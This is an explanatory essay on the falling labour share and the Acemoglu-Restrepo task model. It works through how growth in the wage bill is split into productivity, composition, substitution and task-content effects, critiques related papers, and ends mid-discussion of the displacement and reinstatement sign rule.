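# Task content, automation and the labour share: what the displacement and reinstatement decomposition explains, and whether robots account for differences between countries

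## The wage bill, the labour share and production as a set of tasks

The labour share is the fraction of an economy's income that goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits. The rest is profit and payments to the owners of capital, meaning the machines, software, buildings and land used in production. Economists long treated the labour share as roughly constant. In the United States it has now fallen to the lowest level on record, and they disagree about how much of the fall comes from machines doing work that people used to do. One influential method for estimating this splits the growth in workers' total pay into parts, one of which is meant to capture how the division of tasks between people and machines has changed.

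### Value added and the wage bill

Take a furniture maker that sells $1 million of chairs in a year and buys $400,000 of wood, glue and electricity from other firms. Its value added is the difference, $600,000. Summed over all industries, value added is gross domestic product (GDP). If the firm pays its workers $360,000, that sum is its wage bill, and its labour share is 60%. By definition, then:

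Wage bill = value added × labour share

Now the firm installs a cutting machine, and its labour share drops to 55%. If value added rises to $700,000, the wage bill is $385,000, and the workers as a group earn more than before despite their smaller share. If value added rises only to $640,000, the wage bill falls to $352,000. The wage bill stays the same if value added rises to about $655,000.

Growth in the wage bill is approximately growth in value added plus growth in the labour share. This identity is true by definition, so it explains nothing by itself. It also does not show whether a bigger wage bill means higher pay or more jobs. That depends on how readily people offer more work when pay rises and on imperfections in the labour market. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) leaves both outside its model.

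### Where the labour share has fallen

The most quoted American series covers businesses outside farming and begins in 1947. *Productivity and Costs* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) put the labour share at 52.9% for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest in the series, and the agency then revised the figure to 52.8% (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The share peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives 63.9% for early 2000, but this figure comes from an older release of the data, so the comparison with 2026 is approximate. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in a speech that the decline began in 2001 and has been faster since the pandemic (EconoTimes,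 2026, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*).

The latest year makes a good worked example. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' preliminary figures for the whole business sector, hours worked rose 0.4% and hourly compensation 3.6%, so the wage bill grew by about 4.0%. Output rose 2.5% and its price 4.7%, so value added in current dollars grew by about 7.3%. The labour share therefore fell by roughly 3% of its own level, somewhat under two percentage points, in a year when the wage bill went up. (Consumer prices rose a little faster than pay, and an hour's work bought 0.2% less.)

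Such a quick drop in the labour share, with hours still rising, does not look much like machines putting large numbers of people out of work, but it does not rule out automation. The arithmetic shows only that the price of output rose faster than the labour cost of producing it, and a rise in firms' markups over cost would give the same figures.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) compares the United States with Japan and ten European countries (Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom). Its data for these eleven countries come mainly from EU KLEMS, a database of output, labour and capital by industry. The American labour share fell by 0.1% a year between 1954 and 2019, which compounds to about 6% of its starting level. In the other eleven countries, the average share rose by 0.06% a year between 1995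 and 2021, or about 1.6% in all. Autor and Kausik nevertheless open by describing the labour share as declining in industrialised countries, which is hard to reconcile with their own average.

The two periods differ, but comparing the same years would probably widen the gap, since most of the American fall came after 2000. The European figure needs more caution, because a rise of about one percentage point in a quarter of a century is close to no change, and an average over eleven countries can include some that moved sharply in opposite directions.

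### Self-employment and housing

Employee compensation was 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and as of December the year was on track to be the first below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This figure is not an update of the 52.8%, because the two measures count different people as labour and cover different output.

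Self-employment is the harder of the two problems. A self-employed electrician's income is partly pay for hours worked and partly a return on the van and tools, and nobody records the split. The 49.6% figure counts only employees' pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also counts part of proprietors' income as labour income, assuming that an hour of their work earns the same as an employee's in the same sector.

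The treatment of the self-employed makes a large difference to the measured labour share. Suppose value added is 100, employees earn 50 for four-fifths of the hours worked, and the self-employed work the remaining fifth and earn 15. Leaving out the self-employed gives a labour share of 50%, while counting all their earnings as pay gives 65%. The Bureau's rule counts 12.5 of their earnings as pay, which gives 62.5%. Self-employment also distorts measured changes over time. When shopkeepers close their shops and take supermarket jobs, the employees-only share rises even if no tasks have shifted between people and machines. Comparisons between countries are seriously affected too, because self-employment rates differ widely.

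Housing also distorts the labour share. National accounts treat people who own their homes as landlords renting to themselves, and add this notional rent to GDP, although almost no labour goes into producing it. In an economy where business value added is 100 and the wage bill is 60, adding 10 of notional rent lowers the labour share from 60% to 54.5%. If the rent doubles, the share falls to 50%, even though no tasks have been automated. The Bureau excludes owner-occupied housing, general government and non-profit institutions from its series, which therefore covers only about 76% of GDP. Press accounts, including Crosby's, often still describe the series as a share of GDP.

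According to Barr, as reported by EconoTimes, changes in how statisticians assign income to labour or capital explain part of the American decline, but a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. It is safer to compare changes within one series than levels from two. For example, Autor and Kausik quote an American labour share of 67.8% for 1987, which is higher than the 1960 peak of the nonfarm business series, so their figure must use another definition or an older edition of the data.

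### Substitution and factor-augmenting technology

The oldest explanation for changes in the labour share is that firms respond to prices. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of using machines, firms will use more machines relative to labour, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much more. At σ = 0.5 the ratio of capital to labour rises by about 5%, at σ = 1 by 10%, and at σ = 1.5 by about 15%.

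The rise in relative wages pushes the labour share up because each hour of work costs more, and down because firms use fewer hours per machine. Starting from a labour share of 60%, the 10% rise in relative wages increases it to about 61.1% if σ is 0.5 and reduces it to about 58.9% if σ is 1.5. If σ is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and the share does not change. Autor and Kausik cite numerous studies with estimates of σ between 0.5 and 1.5. Their own estimates are 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other eleven countries pooled, though the second is so imprecise that the true value could well be 1.

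In the standard model of production, technology affects the labour share through the same channel as wages and the rental cost of capital. The model has the form Y = F(A_K K, A_L L), where output Y depends on capital K and labour L, each multiplied by a productivity term. Factor-augmenting technology raises one of those terms, making capital or labour more productive in all the tasks it already does. If every hour of work yields 10% more, labour costs less per unit of work done, and the effect on the labour share is the same as that of a wage cut of about 9%. In this model, the labour share can change only if effective prices change, where an effective price is the wage or the rental cost of capital divided by the matching productivity term.

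For the American labour share to fall from 63.9% to 52.8% with σ at 0.92, the effective price of labour relative to capital would have to drop by a factor of about 300. With σ at 0.5, it would have to fall by 60%, and with σ at 1.5, it would have to rise to two and a half times its initial level. These are rough calculations that mix data from different sources, but they show that the required price change depends heavily on σ. If σ is close to 1, relative prices barely affect the labour share, so something else must have caused the fall.

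### Production as a set of tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo make a more basic objection to the standard model. A welding robot transfers welding from people to capital, without making human welders or the factory's older machines any better at their work. The standard model cannot represent this transfer because it only allows technology to augment labour or capital.

Acemoglu and Restrepo instead treat the task as the basic unit of production. Making a shirt, for example, involves designing it, extracting the fibres, spinning them into yarn, weaving, knitting and dyeing, as well as accounting, marketing, transport and sales. Either people or capital, including software, can do each of these tasks. The allocation determines what they call the task content of production, Γ, which is the share of tasks that labour performs, adjusted for how productive labour and capital are at them.

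Two kinds of technology change this allocation. Automation lets capital take over tasks from labour, as spinning and weaving machines did in the Industrial Revolution and tractors and combine harvesters did on farms. The resulting fall in labour's task content is called the displacement effect. Other technologies create tasks in which people have the advantage, and the resulting rise in task content is called the reinstatement effect. In the nineteenth century, jobs for engineers, machinists, repairmen and conductors appeared while machines were taking over older crafts, and programming and database design later emerged with computers. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. In their model, displacement lowers an industry's labour share whatever the value of σ, and reinstatement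 raises it.

Other economists use similar terms for a different effect. *Technology and jobs*, a review of 127 studies by Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos (2022), defines a "replacement effect" that occurs whenever a new technology lets a firm produce the same output with less labour. A tool that makes every worker faster at the same tasks would count if output did not grow. Acemoglu and Restrepo would class that tool as factor-augmenting technology, with no displacement effect, because no task moves from labour to capital. The review finds more studies that support the effects that create work than studies that support the replacement effect. This finding is compatible with a falling labour share, because it mainly concerns employment and counts studies without measuring the size of the effects. Hötte and colleagues treat the labour share as an indication of labour-saving technology, but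 not as sufficient proof of it.

### Where the task approach came from

The usual starting point is Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), which models inventions that let a firm make the same good with less labour and more capital. Such an invention is profitable only where wages are high enough, so the decision to automate depends on the price of labour as well as on the available technology. Firms in a poor country may therefore have good reason not to adopt a machine that firms in a rich country use, and this widens the productivity gap between the two countries.

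In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers substitute for people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly, and complement people in solving unfamiliar problems and in complex communication. Using official descriptions of American occupations, they found that industries that computerised faster also moved away from routine work faster.

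Daron Acemoglu and Autor turned this into a general model in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011). Each task goes to the low-, middle- or high-skilled workers, or the machines, that can do it most cheaply. A machine that takes over middle-skill tasks can lower the wages of the people who used to do them even while total output grows. This outcome is hard to get from factor-augmenting technology alone.

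These models lacked a steady source of new tasks for labour. If machines only take over tasks, the labour share should keep falling, but for long periods of history it did not. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) models the creation of new tasks alongside automation, and the labour share can stay stable if the two keep pace with each other.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2019 paper applied the idea to data. No statistical office records tasks, so they infer changes in task content from a residual, the part of the change in an industry's labour share that remains after they subtract their estimate of firms' response to prices. Does splitting that residual into displacement and reinstatement explain the changes in labour's share and in pay? And do industrial robots, the most visible and best counted of the automating machines, explain why the labour share has moved so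 differently across countries?

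## The task model: how automation and new tasks change the labour share and wages

Acemoglu and Restrepo can treat a residual as evidence of automation only because they assume a particular model of production. The model starts with a single industry and the tasks needed to produce its output. The labour share depends on which tasks are done by labour and which by capital, and on what each costs.

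### From tasks to the labour share

Number the industry's tasks z from N − 1 up to N, so that their total is always one, and order them so that people's advantage over machines grows with z. For a shirt maker, spinning might come near the bottom and market research near the top. A threshold, I, marks how far automation technology reaches. Above it only people can do the work, and below it machines can do it too:

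Output of a task above I = A_L γ_L(z) l(z)

Output of a task up to I = A_L γ_L(z) l(z) + A_K γ_K(z) k(z)

Here l(z) and k(z) are the labour and capital used in task z, and γ_L(z) and γ_K(z) measure how productive each is at it. The factor-augmenting terms A_L and A_K apply to every task. The plus sign means machines and workers are perfect substitutes within an automated task, so the firm uses whichever is cheaper.

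The tasks combine into the industry's output with an elasticity σ, which measures how readily the firm uses more of one task and less of another when their relative cost changes. If firms use capital in every task up to I, adding up the tasks gives a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = Π [Γ^(1/σ) (A_L L)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − Γ)^(1/σ) (A_K K)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity between tasks is therefore also the elasticity between capital and labour. The term Π captures the productivity gained by giving tasks to the cheaper factor. The function looks like the standard one, except that its share parameter, the task content Γ, now depends on technology:

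Γ = labour's tasks / (labour's tasks + capital's tasks)

"Labour's tasks" means the integral of γ_L(z)^(σ−1) from I to N, and "capital's tasks" means the integral of γ_K(z)^(σ−1) from N − 1 to I. Each is a count of tasks weighted by productivity. When σ = 1, every weight equals one and Γ is N − I.

With competitive firms, the labour share s satisfies

s / (1 − s) = [Γ / (1 − Γ)] × [(W/A_L) / (R/A_K)]^(1−σ)

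where W is the wage and R the rental cost of capital. The left side is labour's income relative to capital's. On the right, the first bracket is the allocation of tasks and the second is the relative effective price of labour.

Automation raises I, which moves tasks from labour's integral to capital's and so lowers Γ. At given factor prices, the labour share therefore falls for any value of σ. If the amounts of capital and labour are fixed instead, wages and rental costs adjust, and the exponent on the first bracket becomes 1/σ. Because this exponent is still positive, price changes can make the fall in the labour share larger or smaller, but they cannot reverse it.

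New tasks raise N. Because the range of tasks always has length one, a new task done by people enters at the top while an old one done by machines drops out at the bottom. This raises Γ and the labour share. The assumption that old tasks drop out is mostly for convenience. Acemoglu and Restrepo also show that a version in which new tasks add to the old ones gives a production function of the same form.

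Factor-augmenting technology works only through the second bracket, whose exponent is close to zero when σ is close to 1. At σ = 0.8, the baseline value in their paper, labour's productivity would have to rise nearly threefold relative to capital's to lower the labour share from 65% to 60% through this channel. Replacing an old welding robot with a better one also does not count as automation, and its effect on the labour share is just as weak.

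### When automation lowers the wage bill

In the simplest case, σ = 1, each task takes a fixed fraction of spending, the second bracket equals one, and the labour share is exactly Γ. If people do 65 of 100 equal tasks and machines take over five of those 65, the labour share falls from 0.65 to 0.60. The wage bill then grows only if value added rises by more than 0.65/0.60 − 1, or 8.3%.

Automation raises value added more when the machines save more money. With capital and labour fixed and σ = 1, automating a small fraction of tasks raises the logarithm of value added by that fraction times ln(cost with labour / cost with capital). For automating 5% of tasks to raise value added by 8.3%, those tasks must on average have cost about five times as much with labour as with machines.

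That threshold is high, and Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation that falls well short of it "so-so". Their example is automated customer service, which displaced human agents without being much better or cheaper. They conclude that mediocre machines threaten pay more than highly productive ones do. The same machine also saves more where labour is scarce and expensive, which they suggest is one reason why automation appears to have had more favourable effects in ageing countries such as Germany, Japan and South Korea than in the United States. New tasks, by contrast, always increase the wage bill in the model, because they raise both output and Γ.

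The bar is so high partly because the capital stock is fixed. When machines take over more tasks, the same capital must cover all of them, so its rental cost rises and much of the saving disappears. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, instead assume that firms can rent unlimited capital at a constant world price. They fit a σ = 1 task model to the European Union and assume that a machine initially saves 20% of the cost of each task it takes over. Their main scenario automates another 5% of all tasks in the market sector and 2.5% in public services. Output rises by 12%, wages by 2.8% and capital income by 23%. With a fixed capital stock, the same automation lowers wages.

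In the example of 100 tasks, the effect of the same 20% saving on the wage bill depends on whether the capital stock can grow. If the price of capital stays constant, value added rises by about 10%, more than the 8.3% needed to keep the wage bill from falling, and the wage bill rises by about 2%. This requires the capital stock to grow by roughly a quarter. If the capital stock is fixed, value added rises by only 0.6% and the wage bill falls by about 7%. The labour share falls by the same five points in both cases.

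So the warning about so-so automation applies mainly in the short run, or when capital is hard to expand. If capital is available at a constant price, owners earn no more per machine than before, competition pushes prices down to cost, and the gain has to go to workers. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a constant price probably goes too far for Europe as a whole, because automation in many countries at once could push up the world price of capital. Their model also has only one type of worker, so we can't infer from a rise in the wage what happens to the people whose tasks disappeared.

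### What the model assumes

The model assumes that capital is cheaper than labour in every task it can do. Where wages are very low, firms may keep people on tasks that a machine could do, as in Zeira's account of poor countries. The threshold I then no longer determines which tasks go to people and which to machines. A change in wages or in factor-augmenting technology can move tasks between them, so the two brackets of the labour-share formula are no longer cleanly separate. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that this movement of tasks would be small compared with the productivity gains from factor-augmenting technology.

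Firms must also be on their labour demand curve, meaning that they hire until the last hour of work adds as much to revenue as it costs. This condition can still hold where there are unions, because an employer can bargain over the wage and then choose how many hours to buy. It fails when an employer has enough power over local workers to hold pay below what the last hour adds to revenue.

Finally, product markets must be competitive. If firms' markups over cost rise from 10% to 20%, a labour share of 65% falls to just under 60%, even if labour and capital keep the same tasks. Automating five tasks in a hundred would cause about the same drop.

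### From one industry to the whole wage bill

An economy has many industries, and the wage bill can change because activity moves between them. Write Y for GDP, χ_i for industry i's share of it, and s_i for that industry's labour share. Then

WL = sum over industries of Y χ_i s_i

Now let everything change a little. If s is the economy-wide labour share and ℓ_i is industry i's share of the total wage bill, then

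d ln(WL) = d ln Y + Σ (s_i/s) dχ_i + Σ ℓ_i d ln s_i

The last term is the change in labour shares within industries. Differentiating the labour-share formula splits it in two:

d ln s_i = [(1 − s_i)/(1 − Γ_i)] d ln Γ_i + (1 − σ)(1 − s_i) d ln ρ_i

where ρ_i is the relative effective price of labour in industry i, the second bracket of the formula without its exponent. Substituting this into the line above gives four terms.

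This numerical example uses an economy with two industries. Manufacturing produces 30% of GDP with a labour share of 60%, and services produce the rest with a labour share of 65%. Over some period GDP grows by 4%, manufacturing shrinks to 28% of GDP, and its labour share drops to 57%. Labour's effective price in manufacturing rises by 5% relative to capital's, σ is 0.8, and nothing changes within services.

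| Effect | Formula | Contribution to growth of the wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | d ln Y | +3.9% |
| Composition | Σ (s_i/s) dχ_i | +0.3% |
| Substitution | Σ ℓ_i (1 − σ)(1 − s_i) d ln ρ_i | +0.1% |
| Task content | Σ ℓ_i [(1 − s_i)/(1 − Γ_i)] d ln Γ_i | −1.5% |
| Total | d ln(WL) | +2.8% |

The derivation essentially requires only that firms are on their labour demand curve. Wages can differ between industries, workers may or may not be able to move between them, and consumers can have any tastes.

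The −1.5% does not capture the total effect of automation on pay, because automation also raises output, and that gain is included in the 3.9% along with everything else that made the economy grow. Automation can also change the composition term. When horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread across the United States, the labour share in agriculture fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870, according to historical data that Acemoglu and Restrepo cite. Total labour demand still rose. Activity moved into industry, which used more labour per dollar of value added, and industry's own labour share rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo interpret the rise in industry's labour share as reinstatement, since factories and offices were creating new kinds of jobs.

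### Can a falling labour share raise wages?

Autor and Kausik ask which labour share would maximise the average wage, given the same trade-off. The average wage is the labour share λ times output per hour, so a 1% cut in λ raises the wage if output per hour rises by more than 1% at the same time. The 8.3% threshold is a specific case of this condition.

The theorem covers any competitive economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Output per hour then depends only on capital per hour, k, and on λ, which represents the choice of technology. For a given k, the wage therefore peaks at a labour share that depends only on k. If that share lies between zero and one and a condition on curvature holds, the peak is unique. An economy with a labour share above that share would raise wages by automating more.

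The theorem does not locate the peak, so they turn to a CES function and data. At σ = 1 their production function reduces to y = A k^(1−λ), where y is output per hour and A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not account for. The effect of the labour share on the wage is then

d ln w / d ln λ = 1 − λ ln k

with a small correction when σ differs from 1. The 1 is the direct loss to workers from a smaller share, and λ ln k is the gain from higher output. For the United States they estimate that a 1% fall in the labour share raises the average wage by 2.40%, with a standard error of 0.04. The effect is positive in all twelve countries, smallest in Italy and largest in Denmark. They conclude that the falling labour share contributed about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other eleven countries, where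 the average share crept up, they find that the rise held wage growth back by about 6%.

The weak point is ln k, the logarithm of capital per hour, because its value depends on the units of money and time. The estimate of 2.40 and an average labour share of about 62% imply a ln k of roughly 5.2, or about $180 of capital for each hour worked in a year. The next table keeps their σ of 0.92 and changes only the unit of money.

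| Unit for capital per hour | k | Wage effect of a 1% fall in the labour share | Implied part of US wage growth, 1954–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cents | 18,000 | +5.7% | +37% |
| Dollars | 180 | +2.4% | +16% |
| Thousands of dollars | 0.18 | −2.0% | −13% |

The sign of a real economic effect cannot depend on whether amounts are measured in dollars or thousands of dollars. The problem comes from treating A as independent of the labour share. Switching from dollars to thousands of dollars divides k^(1−λ) by 1,000^(1−λ), which depends on λ. If A is independent of the labour share in dollars, it cannot also be independent in thousands of dollars, and there is no economic reason to prefer dollars.

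If σ were re-estimated with capital in thousands of dollars, it would have to fall to about 0.05 to give 2.40 again, which is far below the published estimates. Autor and Kausik convert the yen, the pound and the Scandinavian currencies into euros, which puts the eleven countries outside America on one scale, but the result still depends on the choice of the euro.

Economists who work with CES functions know this difficulty. *Do Temporary Workers Face Higher Wage Markdowns?* (2025), a study of Indian car makers, follows a literature going back to 1989 and normalises the function by measuring each input relative to a base value, such as its average, so that the units cancel. Doing this here would also remove the result, because when capital per hour is at its base value, its normalised logarithm is zero and a 1% fall in the labour share lowers the wage by 1%. The size of the productivity gain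 has to come from evidence on how much cheaper machines are than people at the tasks they take over, not from capital per hour. Acemoglu and Restrepo include that comparison through their γ terms, and Bastani and colleagues through their assumed 20%.

TFP, as statisticians normally compute it, is the output growth that remains after subtracting the growth of capital and labour, so it already includes the gains from automation. Autor and Kausik add a separate output gain from the falling labour share, which counts those gains twice and should make their total exceed actual American wage growth by about a fifth. In dollars, however, the separate contributions they calculate add up to within about 1% of actual wage growth. This is some evidence for their version, but the close match probably reflects inconsistencies between the data series, which come from several sources.

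The theorem still holds despite all this, and wages can rise while the labour share falls, as they did in the example with capital at a constant price. But the 16% figure and the finding that labour shares are too high in all twelve countries are no longer supported. The argument also applies only to declines caused by technology or capital accumulation. If the labour share falls because firms gain market power, Autor and Kausik themselves expect wages to fall.

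### Carrying the model forward to AI

In the task model, AI's effect on the labour share depends on how fast it automates tasks and how fast new tasks appear. In an example with σ = 1, the labour share starts at 65% and machines take over one task in a hundred every year. After twenty years, the labour share is 45% if no new tasks appear, 55% if they appear at half the rate of automation, and 65% if they appear at the same rate.

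Elaborate simulations behave in much the same way. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, builds a model in which individual households, firms, the state and foreign owners of AI trade and accumulate wealth. The labour share dips while AI spreads, then settles at about 40% without reinstatement, recovers to about 60% in a balanced case and reaches 67% with the strongest reinstatement. This 27-point range is more than twice the fall in the American labour share since its peak in 1960. Unemployment is just as sensitive. It rises towards half the workforce if there is no reinstatement and most displaced labour ends up out of work, but settles at 10% to 20% with balanced reinstatement and moderate job losses.

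In the central setting, Wossnig assumes that new tasks offset half of displacement, with a range from 30% to 70%, and bases this on Acemoglu and Restrepo's results for the United States since 1987. This is a sensible starting point, but it assumes that AI will create work at the same rate as computers and industrial robots did. The model also assumes that new tasks are as productive as the automated ones, which rules out so-so new tasks.

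Other models leave out reinstatement. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), the labour share falls steadily as the automation threshold rises and reaches zero when machines do everything. This result follows almost directly from the absence of new tasks in the model. Bastani and colleagues treat their five-point shift as net of any new tasks, so their scenarios are consistent with either slow automation and no new tasks or fast automation and many new tasks.

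In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026), the automation frontier can also only advance, but AI makes people more productive in the tasks that still need them. If that effect and economic growth are strong enough, labour income stays substantial even as automation approaches completion. Total labour income can also shrink because fewer jobs need a person, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026), firms build up AI as a stock of capital, and better AI raises wages unless it substitutes for labour much more easily than standard estimates suggest.

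The labour share can recover without new tasks. *AI and Scale* (2026) models firms that must pay a fixed cost to train an AI system before they can use it. Applied to computer vision, the model projects that 23% of firms, employing 60% of workers, will adopt the technology by 2035. In the model, the labour share falls and then rises because the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI drops from above one to below one as automation spreads. A U-shaped path in the actual labour share over the coming years would therefore not by itself show that AI was creating new tasks for people.

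The historical record of new job titles may be the best guide to a plausible rate of reinstatement, but it is not very precise. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. By its figures, 3.8% of labour in 1990 was in titles added during the 1980s, and 11.4% of labour in 2000 was in titles added during the 1990s. The same paper quotes an older series by the economist Jeffrey Lin, based on different catalogues of job titles, in which employment in new work falls from 8.2% in 1990 to 4.4% in 2000. The two series differ even on whether new work was speeding up or slowing down as computers spread through offices. A new title also does not necessarily raise Γ, since it may only rename existing work or replace one human task with another.

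## How task content is measured and split into displacement and reinstatement

The four terms derived from the task model hold for very small changes, and one of them contains Γ, which nobody can observe. To apply the terms to published accounts, Acemoglu and Restrepo replace each small change with the difference between two years. They calculate the change in task content as what remains after subtracting the other terms.

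### From industry accounts to a residual

The calculation requires four series for each industry: value added, pay to labour, the wage and the rental cost of capital. The subscript 0 marks the first year and t the last. Y now stands for real GDP per head, and the wage bill is also per head, so that population growth is not counted as growth in labour demand. Changes are measured as differences in natural logarithms. One log point is a difference of 0.01, and for small changes the number of log points is close to the percentage change.

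The productivity effect is the growth of GDP per head:

Productivity effect = ln Y_t − ln Y_0

The composition effect keeps every industry's labour share at its final value and changes only the industries' shares of GDP:

Composition effect = ln(Σ χ_i,t s_i,t) − ln(Σ χ_i,0 s_i,t)

If all industries had the same labour share, this would be zero however much activity moved between them. The rest of the growth in the wage bill comes from labour shares changing within industries, with the GDP shares at their initial values:

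Within-industry change = ln(Σ χ_i,0 s_i,t) − ln(Σ χ_i,0 s_i,0)

These three terms add up exactly to the growth of the wage bill, and they would do so under any theory of production. The task model comes in only at the next step, which estimates how much of each industry's change is a response to prices:

Substitution effect in i = (1 − σ)(1 − s_i,0)(Δ ln W_i − Δ ln R_i − g)

Here Δ is the change between the two years and g is the growth of A_L relative to A_K over the same period. Subtracting g turns the relative wage into the relative effective price of labour.

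The change in task content is the remainder:

Change in task content in i = Δ ln s_i − substitution effect in i

Weighting each industry by its initial share of the wage bill, ℓ_i,0, and adding up gives the figure for the whole economy.

The rental cost R needs some care, because nobody quotes a rent for a factory that a firm owns. The Bureau of Labor Statistics infers it by dividing capital income by the quantity of capital, and capital income is simply what remains of value added after pay. Extra profit from market power therefore counts as a higher rental cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo also give an equivalent formula that uses the quantities of labour and capital instead of their prices:

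Change in task content in i = σ Δ ln s_i + (1 − σ)(1 − s_i,0)(Δ ln L_i − Δ ln K_i + g)

In this version, with σ at 0.8, four-fifths of any change in an industry's labour share is counted as a change in its task content, whatever caused it. The second term adjusts this figure according to whether capital per worker grew faster or slower than g.

### Choosing σ and g

No statistical table lists σ or g, so Acemoglu and Restrepo have to assume values for them. They set σ at 0.8 in every industry, a figure from a 2014 working paper by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. The final version of that paper, *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval 2021), gives a lower range of 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing.

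Estimating σ is hard because wages, capital and technology all change together. If firms use more capital per worker after wages rise, they may be responding to the wage, or a new technology may have changed both. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that national time series of output, inputs and marginal products cannot separate these two explanations. Oberfield and Raval therefore use data on individual factories and compare places with different wages. Local technology could influence those wages too, so they use instrumental variables, which are sources of wage variation that should be unrelated to local technology. One is climate, which affects wages by changing how many people want to live in a place.

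Oberfield and Raval find an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 within a factory. The figure for manufacturing as a whole is higher because a rise in wages also moves sales from labour-intensive factories to capital-intensive ones. This shift accounts for about a third of all substitution. The decomposition needs an elasticity that includes such shifts between firms. When Oberfield and Raval also allow the range of available techniques to change, the elasticity lies somewhere between their main estimate and 1, so 0.8 remains defensible for changes over several decades.

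For g, Acemoglu and Restrepo use the average growth of labour productivity, 2% a year from 1947 to 1987 and 1.46% a year from 1987 to 2017. A_L would have grown at these rates if all technological progress had been labour-augmenting. Some of it took other forms, including automation, so the rates are upper bounds on the growth of A_L.

When σ is below 1, overstating g makes the estimated substitution effect too low, so too small a fall in the labour share is attributed to task content. The assumption therefore biases the results against finding displacement. De Nardis and Parente (2021), in *Technology, Task and wage-bill changes in the EU countries*, use the same reasoning for France, Germany, Italy and Spain, but with each sector's own growth in hourly productivity instead of one rate for all sectors. They also set σ at 0.8 for all four countries, which is mostly a convention, since the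 estimates they collect from earlier studies range from 0.06 for France to 1.54 for Italy.

### A worked example

An example economy has two industries. Over ten years, industry A's share of value added falls from 40% to 35%, and its labour share falls from 0.60 to 0.54. Industry B's share of value added rises from 60% to 65%, and its labour share rises from 0.70 to 0.735. GDP per head grows by 15 log points. In both industries, wages relative to capital costs rise by 5 log points more than g, and σ is 0.8.

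At the start, industry A pays 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 of GDP to labour and industry B pays 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. The economy-wide labour share is therefore 0.66, and A accounts for 36.4% of the wage bill. The next table shows the calculation through to each industry's contributions, in log points.

| Step | A | B | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in labour share, Δ ln s | −10.5 | +4.9 | −0.7 |
| Substitution effect | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
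| Change in task content | −10.9 | +4.6 | −1.1 |
| Task content × share of wage bill | −4.0 | +2.9 | −1.1 |

If the changes happen at an even pace, A's −4.0 is the economy's displacement effect and B's +2.9 is its reinstatement effect. The composition effect is ln(0.66675/0.657), or +1.5, because activity moved towards the industry with the higher labour share. The wage bill grows by 16.0 log points, about 17%. The economy-wide labour share ends at 66.7%, slightly above where it began, so the labour share can stay stable or rise even when displacement is substantial.

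Adding up the pieces gives 15.0 + 1.5 + 0.3 − 4.0 + 2.9 = 15.7, which is short of 16.0. The gap comes from the linear approximation, which uses the weighted average of the two industries' log changes, −0.7, instead of the exact within-industry change, ln(0.657/0.66), or −0.5. This error always makes labour look slightly worse off than it is, because a weighted average of logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the weighted average. Its size is about half the variance of the industries' log changes, so it grows when industries diverge over long periods.

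De Nardis and Parente avoid the gap by subtracting the other effects from the exact within-industry change. That moves the error into the task-content term, which in this example would be −0.8 instead of −1.1. The task-content term then no longer equals the sum of displacement and reinstatement.

### The sign rule

The residual is a net figure. To split it, Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that over any five years an industry either automates or introduces new tasks, but does not do both. They then take a five-year moving average of each industry's yearly changes in task content and sort the results by sign:

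Displacement in year t = Σ ℓ_i,0 × min(0, average change in task content of i from t − 2 to t + 2)

Reinstatement in year t = Σ ℓ_i,0 × max(0, average change in task content of i from t − 2 to t + 2)

Adding these up over the years gives the cumulative effects. The argument for the either/or assumption comes from their earlier model of innovation, in which wages and capital costs determine which kind of technology is worth developing in an industry at a given time. De Nardis and Parente call the assumption "relatively strict".

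The rule treats an industry's net change in task content over five years as either all displacement or all reinstatement. This is hard to reconcile with the history of computers, which both removed and created office work, often in the same firms. If an industry loses 10% of its task content to machines and gains 8% from new tasks in the same five years, the rule records 2% displacement and no reinstatement. The net change is correct, but displacement and reinstatement are each understated by 8 percentage points.

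| Lost to machines | Gained from new tasks | Measured displacement | Measured reinstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2% | 0 |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 10% | 12% | 0 | 2% |

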